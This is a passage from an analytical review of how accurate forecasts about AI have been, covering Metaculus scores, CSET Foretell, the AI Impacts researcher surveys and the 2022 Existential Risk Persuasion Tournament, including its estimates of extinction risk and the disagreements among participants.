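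The simulations show that the crowd may have been well calibrated, but forecasters can be well calibrated while knowing very little. Always answering 50% is also a low standard for comparison. In the narrower category, about 36.5% of the questions had resolved "yes", so a forecaster who gave that probability every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd's 0.237. Nobody knew the exact rate beforehand, but a forecaster could have guessed that fewer than half of the proposed events would happen. Metaculus was right that the critics' figure came from a subset, but its larger sample shows only a modest improvement over always answering 50%.

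### Comparing yes-or-no questions with numeric ones

Metaculus also reported that its users did better on 88 numeric questions, with a CRPS of 0.096. It rescaled every question's range to run from 0 to 1, so the CRPS was an average of Brier scores over all thresholds in the range.

Many of those thresholds are very easy to judge. If the best score on a benchmark is 60%, hardly anyone doubts that next year's will be above 20%, but that threshold still counts towards the average. Yes-or-no questions normally use a threshold that people are unsure about. The baselines reflect this difference, since a flat distribution scored 0.172 on the numeric questions and a constant 50% scores 0.25 on binary ones.

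Dividing each score by its baseline makes the comparison fairer:

| | Binary score | Skill score, binary | Numeric score | Skill score, numeric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.17 | 0.096 | 0.44 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.27 | 0.103 | 0.40 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0 | 0.172 | 0 |

Forecasters still score better on numeric questions, but this result also depends on the range set for each question. Suppose a forecaster gives the single number 60 and the true value is 50. On a range from 0 to 100, her rescaled CRPS is 0.10 and the flat distribution's is 0.083, so her skill score is −0.2. On a range from 0 to 200, her CRPS is 0.05 and the flat distribution's is 0.146, so her skill score is 0.66. Metaculus's figures are good evidence that its users beat a flat distribution on numeric AI questions, since its resampling test put the probability of a chance result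 below one in a thousand, but they can't establish that people forecast numbers better than yes-or-no outcomes.

Comparing two aggregates on the same questions avoids this problem. The Metaculus Prediction was more accurate than the Community Prediction on binary questions and slightly less accurate on numeric ones. Making the forecasts more extreme had improved them on binary questions, but Metaculus explained that it increased the error on the numeric questions where the crowd did worst, because the crowd was already overconfident on them.

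### Whether yes-or-no questions were event-like

Metaculus sorted its questions by the form of the answer, not by whether they were trend-like or event-like. Its numeric group included event-like questions about dates, such as when someone will announce the first general AI system.

In the July 2021 analysis, 41 of the 45 resolved binary questions had the event-like form "Will this development occur by this date?" But many of the developments were results on some measure of AI progress, so the group included a good deal of trend forecasting.

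Metaculus's users overestimated how many of the developments in these 41 questions would happen. Their probabilities implied 17 or 18, and 11 happened. If the forecasts had been calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer happening would have been about 2.5%. AI developments tend to arrive together, so the real chance was higher and the evidence of overestimation is weaker than it would be for independent questions. The questions were also short-term, with a median horizon of 77 days.

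On the questions about dates, fewer events had happened than users forecast. Counting both resolved and unresolved questions, users had given 11 events at least a 25% chance of having happened by the time of the count. Their forecasts implied that roughly six to eight of these should have happened, and four had. Six of the seven date questions that had resolved did so earlier than forecast, but looking only at those leaves out the slow cases, because a question about when something will happen can't resolve until it does.

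Some of the developments did not happen for reasons unrelated to what AI systems could do. In one case nobody seemed to have tried to improve the score. In another, a system met the technical specification, but its makers had not submitted the work to a journal, which the question also required. This may partly explain why Metaculus's users overestimated developments on short deadlines while the tournament's forecasters underestimated benchmark progress. The two sets of questions also covered different periods, so the contrast is only suggestive.

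### Longer horizons and smaller samples

Metaculus's track-record page also gave Brier scores for forecasts made at different times before a question resolved. These were the figures for binary questions in 2023, with the AI figures covering the narrower category:

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community Prediction, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI | All questions | Community Prediction, all |
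|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 1,710 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 1,463 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 777 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 334 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 | 57 | 0.133 |

A year ahead, the Community Prediction on AI was slightly worse than a constant 50%. The Metaculus Prediction, which combined forecasts from the same users, did not become less accurate at longer horizons. Both patterns are fragile. One 90% forecast of something that did not happen has a Brier score of 0.81, which adds 0.06 to an average over 13 questions. The rows also contain different questions, because only a long-lived question has a forecast from a year before it resolved. Across the whole site, long-lived questions resolved "yes" less often, which makes a good Brier score easier to get.

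In the AI Progress tournament, the Open Philanthropy analyst found no relation between the log score and the time from a question's closing to its resolution. The 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of time. If the unit was a day, as seems likely from the small numbers, the interval includes a loss of up to 0.7 points a year, enough to erase the tournament's average score. The result is therefore weak evidence that forecasts two years ahead were as good as forecasts a few months ahead.

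### Laws and company decisions

Metaculus's AI questions covered laws, export bans and company strategies as well as technical progress. The first three kinds are the clearest event-like questions in the collection, but Metaculus published only pooled scores, so its reply doesn't show how accurate its users were on policy. Its later work has largely turned to how well AI systems make forecasts, which is the subject of *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses. The pooled scores from 2023 appear to be the latest on how well Metaculus's users forecast AI.

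The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, launched another platform, Foretell, in 2020 to give policymakers forecasts on technology and security policy. CSET's *Future Indices* explains that the platform was meant to connect large scenarios with specific short-run questions that a crowd could answer. *The Making of a Top Forecaster* (Pineda, 2020) reports that more than 500 people had accuracy scores on 20 questions by November 2020.

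CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results*, published the following March, tested the crowd's accuracy on 16 resolved questions about trends in quantities with a measured history. CSET projected the past data forward by exponential smoothing, which gives the most weight to recent values, and checked whether the crowd had anticipated how far the actual figure would depart from the projection. The crowd did better than the projections overall, a more demanding comparison than Metaculus's flat distribution. However, some questions had stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters may have seen part of the answer. CSET decided to close future questions earlier.

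CSET also tried out a policy question, the future of the relationship between the US Defense Department and Silicon Valley. It broke this into smaller questions and collected forecasts from both the crowd and people with a stake in the matter. The exercise could have compared insiders with generalists on event-like questions, but it was meant to inform a debate and produced no published ranking of the two groups' accuracy on AI policy.

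Foretell became part of a larger programme called INFER in January 2022, and the research organisation RAND later took over INFER. RAND reports that its selected "Pro" forecasters were more accurate than its general crowd in 2024. The comparison is a running total over the programme's resolved questions, which covered geopolitics, technology and policy, so it does not isolate forecasts about AI laws or company decisions. RAND has since closed the platform but keeps the questions and the forecasters' accuracy standings in a public archive, so it may be possible to score the AI policy questions separately.

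## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2026

Forecasting platforms are open to anyone, so their results don't show what AI researchers as a group expect. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It kept the questions almost identical so the results can be compared. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reported the latest results in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

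Most of the questions are event-like, although AI Impacts does not use that label. They are about when machines will be able to do something, or how likely a disaster is.

### From invitations to a combined forecast

AI Impacts invites everyone who has recently published at certain leading venues and whose address it can find. The first two surveys used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, according to *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2023 AI Impacts added three conferences and a journal, which brought the number of invitations to about 20,000. According to its *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the method, the invitation gives the topic as "the future of AI progress" and does not mention risk. Respondents receive about $50 regardless of how accurate their forecasts are.

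The response rate has fallen with each survey, from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, reports that 19,874 invitations in 2024 brought 2,052 replies. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues on the list.

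AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points on a probability curve. Some researchers give the number of years until an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, while others give the probability that it will have happened by three fixed dates. The analysts fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts at zero and can have a long tail, to each person's three answers. They then average the curves year by year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

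The date when the combined forecast reaches 50% may not match what most researchers think. If three researchers put the chance of an event by 2042 at 90%, 45% and 15%, the average is 50%, so the combined forecast is 2042. But only one of the three thinks the event is more likely than not by then. The method of combining answers can also move the date by decades. In 2016, the median answer for a 50% chance of automating all human labour was 100 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), while the combined curve took about 120 years to reach 50%.

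### Dates for high-level machine intelligence

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks other respondents when every occupation will be fully automatable. The combined forecasts have been:

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year, every task | 50% year, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
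| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

(Accounts of the 2023 survey, such as VentureBeat's, give 2060 for the 2022 forecast on tasks.)

The largest change came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts also recruited from more publication venues for the 2023 survey, so a small part of the change may come from asking different people.

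Researchers moved the date for tasks earlier in all three revisions. Forecasters who use their information well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long run in one direction would suggest that researchers were too slow to adjust. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. Researchers put the date for occupations about 28 years later in 2022 than in 2016, then put it 48 years earlier in the next survey. Such a large change in fourteen months strongly suggests that they did not hold firm views about the date.

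### How the wording changes the date

Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 56 years later in the 2024 survey and more than a century later in 2022. AI Impacts assigns the two questions at random, so the gap does not come from asking different kinds of researchers. Both questions are about what will be feasible, so slow adoption by employers does not explain the gap either.

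Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large. One possible cause is that researchers who receive the occupations question start by considering particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may remind them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

Asking for a probability instead of a year also produces later forecasts. In the 2016 survey, researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a median answer of 40 years. Those asked for the probability that it would exist within 40 years gave a median of 30%, when consistent answers would have been about 50%.

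AI Impacts deliberately tests several wordings and reports the differences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys. These effects would also make it hard to score the researchers' accuracy. If machines able to do all human work arrived in 2060, the 2024 respondents would have been 18 years too early on one question and 38 years too late on the other.

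### Milestones that have come due

The surveys also ask about narrower achievements, and these forecasts are the only direct test of the researchers' accuracy so far. In 2016 AI Impacts and its collaborators asked researchers about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. These milestones are event-like in form, but many depend on steady trends in what AI systems can do.

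Patrick Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that ten of the milestones had been reached by early 2023; the researchers' answers had implied nine. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been 0.26 if the researchers had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything correspondingly sooner.

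The researchers therefore had the overall pace about right. But someone who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would be reached, and gave each one a 31% chance, would also have scored about 0.21. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, but the comparison suggests that the researchers were not very good at predicting which milestones would come first. Levermore also made the rulings himself, years after the forecasts, and acknowledged that some were subjective.

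*There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, a press article reposted by Jimmys Post, reports that Grace and her co-authors say in their defence that the 2016 survey did a "fairly good job of forecasting". In the same article, the philosopher Émile Torres objects that many AI experts lack a good record of predicting future developments. Levermore's score supports Grace and her co-authors on the average pace, but it does not show much skill beyond that.

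Forecasts for individual milestones were sometimes too late and sometimes too early. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and language models could do this within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but no robot did. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, compared with 90 for the best student. DeepSeek ran the test itself, but even if the score is somewhat inflated, the forecast was more than twenty years too late.

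In other cases, whether AI has met a milestone depends on how strictly one reads the question. The researchers expected AI to beat the best players of the video game StarCraft II by about 2022. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019, which looks early, but it did not meet the question's full condition of winning at least half its games against the best players while working from video of the screen.

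The hardest mathematical milestone may also have arrived early. VentureBeat reports that the 2023 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing problems such as a Millennium Prize problem within 27 years, or by about 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each Millennium Prize problem. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catastrophe* (2026) reports that OpenAI shared a solution to one of them in September 2026, and that mathematicians who had also used advanced models were claiming credit for a solution of their own. If OpenAI's proof is correct and its model did the work without help, the milestone came about 24 years before the date by which respondents gave it a 50% chance. The institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before it considers an award.

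Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' expected dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 shorter-term milestones, according to the paper on the 2023 survey, as quoted by IFLScience. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reports that researchers expected AI to write a bestseller in 2049 when asked in 2016, but before 2030 when asked in 2023.

### Extinction and similar outcomes

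In the 2016 survey, each researcher divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%. AI Impacts took the median for each outcome separately, so the five medians need not add up to 100%. They add up to 80%, which means that together they do not match any single researcher's answer.

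In 2022 AI Impacts added more direct questions about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the 1,321 answers to the general version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for 2024.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift in the group can move the median from one to the other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. In 2024 the share was 51% across the three versions of the direct question, and the mean had risen by only about two percentage points.

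Question wording also affects these estimates. In 2023, researchers who were asked about disasters caused by human inability to control AI gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for disasters from AI advances in general. The general question includes everything in the narrower one, so its probability cannot be lower. AI Impacts also acknowledges that the questions do not separate literal extinction from other severe losses of human power. XPT participants estimated extinction separately, so their figures are not directly comparable with the survey's.

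Some respondents may also have meant much smaller probabilities than they wrote. In a study by Karger and colleagues, one group gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who thinks the risk is one in a million and wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI give similar or somewhat higher numbers. Her reply is persuasive about the median, but a considered answer of 5% could still be inaccurate.

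### Whether worried researchers were more likely to reply

About nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 did not reply, and they may have different views from those who did. Self-selection can have large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question before a discussion of the subject. Their mean was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers surveyed in 2023, although the audience also answered more than two years later and chose from ranges of probabilities.

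AI Impacts can largely rule out one form of this bias, in which researchers quit the survey when they reach the questions about extinction. In 2023, 95% of those who started the survey reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. The same calculation can't rule out bias from people who never started the survey, because they far outnumber respondents.

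AI Impacts has only indirect evidence about the people who did not reply. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Those who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" also gave a median risk estimate of 5%, so committed safety researchers did not produce the result. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher risks and earlier dates, so the two biases affect the results in opposite directions.

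### Disagreement about disasters and about milestones

AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of human extinction from AI. In 2024, 51% of those surveyed gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave it at least a 25% chance. In 2023, about 42% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%.

A quarter of the experts in LEAP's 2025 survey put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. This gap of 51 percentage points is much larger than the 15 points between the median answer on extinction (10%) and the top quarter (25% or more), but the spreads are similar when measured in odds. Going from 10% to 25% triples the odds, while going from 30% to 81% multiplies them by about ten, or roughly three for each half of the range. Researchers therefore seem to disagree at least as much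 about extinction as about a hard technical milestone, although the two surveys asked different people.

Some of the warnings rest on the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. In 2016, 29% of respondents thought it likely that this argument was broadly correct, and 50% thought it unlikely. In 2024, respondents split almost evenly on how fast AI should develop, with 34% preferring a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. These 2024 answers are preferences, so they can't be scored as forecasts about policy.

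### What researchers' answers can show without scoring

Respondents face no penalty for careless answers, and the questions are often unclear about what would count. The forecasts are also conditional on science continuing without major disruption, so a missed date might not count against a forecast if there had been a war or a ban on AI research.

Even a clear outcome would often be weak evidence of how accurate a forecast was. The combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If it has not arrived by then, that forecast will have almost the same Brier score as a forecast of 1%.

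Grace points out that individual researchers disagree so much that most of them must be fairly inaccurate, although their combined forecast could still be good. One of her reasons for publishing the answers holds even if they are inaccurate. People had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys are strong evidence against this.

Her other reason is that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and a large number of well-informed people will often guess better than whoever is making the decision. The surveys offer less support for this claim about accuracy. AI researchers read the same papers and react to the same products, so averaging their answers may not remove their errors. Their record on milestones gives some reason to trust them on the general pace of technical progress, but much less reason to trust a particular date for high-level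 machine intelligence. That record doesn't test their estimates of extinction risk.

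## Agreement and disagreement in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute paid specialists and superforecasters to try to persuade one another in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Both groups forecast near-term AI trends and AI disasters, so their answers are an early test of the common summary. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes them as the first public forecasts of AI timelines and extinction risk by superforecasters who had an incentive to be accurate.

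### Participants, stages and payments

The XPT ran from June to October and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Several of the institute's posts reverse these two numbers, which must be a mistake because 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI risk.

The experts specialised in AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. Thirty AI specialists answered the question about an AI catastrophe, and 29 the one about extinction. Far fewer answered other AI questions, because participants concentrated on some of the tournament's 59 questions. Only five AI specialists forecast whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and only five or six forecast computing costs. Hadshar therefore reports the computing cost forecasts of all experts together, about a third of whom specialised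 in neither AI nor existential risk in general.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then formed teams that mixed the two groups, and in the final stage each mixed team read the arguments of another. Participants could revise their forecasts along the way, and each team wrote a rationale summarising its members' arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog review of the results, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, so that the two groups would converge on good forecasts.

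The institute paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and also predicted other people's forecasts accurately.

### Reciprocal scoring

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts against outcomes, so the XPT used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy arrives slowly.

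A participant first gives her own probability of an event, such as AI causing human extinction by 2100, and then predicts the superforecasters' and the experts' answers. The closer her predictions are to the groups' actual answers, the better her score. The median answers on AI extinction were 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts, so a participant who predicted 0.5% and 3% would score very well, whether her own probability was 10% or 0.01%.

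The method can still encourage participants to study the evidence. If a participant expects the others to study it carefully and report what they find, her own best estimate is also her best prediction of their answers, so she has a reason to make it accurate. The incentive is weaker when she knows that the others start from different assumptions. After a few weeks of discussion, an XPT participant could learn that most superforecasters considered the risk tiny, predict their answers correctly and remain unconvinced.

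### Near-term AI questions

The organisers wrote that participants agreed significantly more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk, though the near-term answers still varied noticeably. They had planned a separate post on the consensus about AI progress but cut it from the series, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The full tournament report found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most concerned about AI risk and those least concerned. These groups are not the same as the experts and the superforecasters, so the finding does not show that the experts and the superforecasters agreed.

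One question asked how much the developer of the largest AI experiment would spend on computing by the end of 2024. According to Hadshar, the median forecast was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among all experts. The superforecasters' median 95th percentile, the figure they thought spending had only a 5% chance of exceeding, was $70 million. The two groups therefore disagreed substantially, since the experts' median was near the top of the range that a typical superforecaster considered plausible.

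Expressed as an odds ratio, this gap is about nine, slightly larger than the 8.1 for extinction by 2100. A lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) fitted to the superforecasters' two figures gives about a 10% chance of spending above $60 million, while the experts' median implies a 50% chance. This calculation relies on an assumed curve and on small samples of about 32 superforecasters and at most 21 experts.

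Forecasters with low estimates had usually multiplied current costs by a modest factor. One team noted that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Forecasters with high estimates started from what technology companies could afford, or from what governments had spent on past megaprojects, and assumed that spending would rise quickly towards those levels.

On computing per dollar, the XPT asked forecasters to predict the lowest retail price of a fixed amount of processing speed on a widely used chip. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar converts the superforecasters' median for 2024 to 7 × 10¹⁷ calculations per dollar. She compares this with a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher who had modelled when developers would have enough computing power for "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial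 Revolution. Cotra expected 3.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations per dollar in 2025, about five times as many. Much of the gap may come from large companies' discounts, which Cotra included and the XPT question excluded.

Hadshar writes that the experts' forecasts on costs and efficiency were generally closer to Cotra's by about a factor of ten. That cannot be true of the 2024 forecasts for computing per dollar, where the superforecasters were only a factor of five away from her, or for training costs, where the experts' median was less than twice the superforecasters'. The larger differences probably concern later years. For example, high-end forecasts of training costs for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would grow 11% a year according to superforecasters, or about 15-fold over the 26 years, and 19.5% a year according to experts, or about 100-fold.

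The groups came closer to agreeing about training efficiency, measured by how much less computing it takes to train a model to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Superforecasters' predictions for 2024 and 2030 imply that efficiency would improve by 23% to 58% a year, while experts' predictions imply 41% to 70%. Efficiency had improved 44-fold in the seven years to 2019, or about 72% a year, so both groups expected progress to slow. Some teams argued that such rapid growth rarely lasts.

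Because both groups made the same assumption, their agreement about training efficiency is weak evidence that they were right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the tournament's near-term questions.

### Dates for advanced AI

The groups disagreed more visibly about when AI would reach a high level of general ability. One question defined advanced AI as a single system that could pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner and a set of interview-level programming problems. This question is partly trend-like and partly event-like. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, while the median among the nine AI specialists who answered was 2046.

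The Bostrom question is more clearly event-like. These were the medians for the chance that he would affirm the existence of AGI, as Hadshar reports them:

| Deadline | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists | Odds ratio, AI specialists to superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% | 9.8 |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% | 3.3 |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% | 2.3 |

The disagreement was largest for the nearest date. The ratio of 9.8 is very uncertain because it comes from only five AI specialists, but even the larger group of 12 to 15 experts gave odds for 2030 that were three times the superforecasters'. These answers suggest that the agreement on "near-term trends" mentioned in the common summary does not necessarily extend to near-term events.

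### Catastrophe and extinction

The XPT defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years. It defined extinction as AI wiping out humanity or reducing it to fewer than 5,000 people. The expert figures here cover only AI specialists, unlike the expert figure for training costs.

| Outcome | Deadline | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
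| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7.2 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6.3 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8.1 |

The gap between the groups was largest for 2100 in percentage points, but largest for 2030 as a ratio. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million, while AI specialists put it at one in 5,000. Few people can reliably tell such small probabilities apart, so the exact ratio means little. Superforecasters also differed widely among themselves. In the first stage, one gave extinction by 2030 a 21.9% chance and at least one gave it zero.

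The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in percentage points, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The two gaps are almost the same when measured in odds. Nuclear specialists gave a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 and superforecasters gave 0.074%, an odds ratio of 7.5, compared with 8.1 for AI.

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the disagreement about extinction. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The starting figures are lower than in the table because not everyone answered the follow-up survey. The odds ratio between the two groups fell from about 9 to about 6, so most of the gap remained under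 this assumption. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a separate project on the causes of the disagreement.

### Similar trends, different conclusions

Hadshar also tested whether the groups' different trend forecasts could explain their different views of transformative AI. She entered their forecasts of training costs and efficiency into a model by Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. The model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' figures and 65% with the experts' figures, an odds ratio of only 1.6.

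When the organisers asked participants directly, superforecasters gave transformative AI by 2070 a 3.75% chance and experts gave it 16%, an odds ratio of 4.9. Both groups' answers were far below the probabilities the model produced from their own trend forecasts.

The two sets of figures rest on different definitions of transformative AI. In Epoch's model, it means AI that matches people at some economically transformative task. The survey defined its arrival as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous record. The participants also had not endorsed the model, and probably rejected some of its assumptions. Even so, the comparison suggests that the groups disagreed less about how fast spending and efficiency would grow than about what that growth would lead to. If so, knowing a forecaster's answers to trend-like questions does little to help predict her answer to an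 event-like one.

### Questions about government action

The XPT can't support what the common summary says about AI policy. Hadshar's posts on the AI results cover risk, timelines, computing and spending, and none of the questions in them asks whether a government will pass an AI law, ban a kind of model or sign a treaty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, which covers the questions with known outcomes, doesn't list AI policy among its subjects either. The published AI results therefore contain no medians on AI policy to compare between the two groups.

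The closest substitute is the risk of nuclear war, which depends on what governments do. The groups' forecasts were closest on this risk in percentage points, though their extinction figures were not especially close in odds.

In their arguments about AI risk, some participants expected regulation to reduce the danger, and others expected it to fail. This disagreement may have contributed to the gap in extinction forecasts, but the XPT's AI questions did not measure it separately.

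The organisers also asked how participants would divide resources among different risks, which measures preferences rather than forecasts. When allocating an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups put the largest share into AI. In another version, participants divided $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. After the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. The groups therefore had fairly similar priorities despite an eightfold difference in the odds they gave for extinction. One likely reason is that superforecasters thought the world was spending too little on AI relative to the size of the risk, even if they considered nuclear catastrophe more probable.

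### How little the discussion changed

The teams argued about extinction in terms of both whether advanced AI would arrive in time and how it could kill everyone. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. They also expected people to defend themselves. Worried participants replied that AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies that do not exist yet, and that it might only need to succeed once.

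Four months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants, and Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially moved the other. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports how the spread of dates for advanced AI changed within each group during the tournament. Measured by the standard deviation, it shrank by 38% among superforecasters and grew by 35% among AI specialists. On the Bostrom question, it shrank by 42% among superforecasters and roughly tripled among AI specialists. Only nine AI specialists answered the first question and five the second, so one or two people could have caused the increases. The superforecasters' convergence is better established, but some of them may have moved towards their team's average.

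Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. They point out that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts over the long range but not over the short range. Another possible explanation is that short-range evidence does little to settle long-range questions, so two careful people can agree about the next two years and still disagree about 2100.

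Karger and colleagues also found that the strong believers overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. This is better evidence of bias, because the believers had months to learn what the others thought.

### Lower risks from the better predictors

Participants who were good at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. This was true within both groups, and Hadshar's figures for the top fifth of scorers show how large the difference was for AI by 2100:

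| Outcome | All superforecasters | Top superforecasters (16 people) | All AI specialists | Top AI specialists (5 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The top AI specialists considered extinction less likely than the typical superforecaster did. If skill at predicting other people's answers (reciprocal scoring) is a sign of good judgment about the distant future, this favours the lower estimates. There is some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also make more accurate short-range forecasts, but none yet that they make more accurate forecasts over decades.

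The result could also arise without any difference in judgment, because people often assume that others think as they do. Someone who gives extinction a 0.3% chance and assumes that superforecasters agree will predict their median almost perfectly, while someone who gives 10% and makes the same assumption will be far off. The overestimates that Karger and colleagues found among strong believers are consistent with this. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

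Some forecasters with good records give higher risks than the XPT's superforecasters did. In Hadshar's comparison of the XPT with other forecasts, Metaculus's forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' median. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance that AI takes control from humanity by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe happened first. Takeover is a broader outcome than extinction, but that probably does not explain the whole difference.

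### Selection, effort and anchoring

Critics objected that the experts were unusually worried people. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority. Experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%), so those who stayed may have been especially interested in the subject. The institute accepts that the experts who signed up are not representative of their fields.

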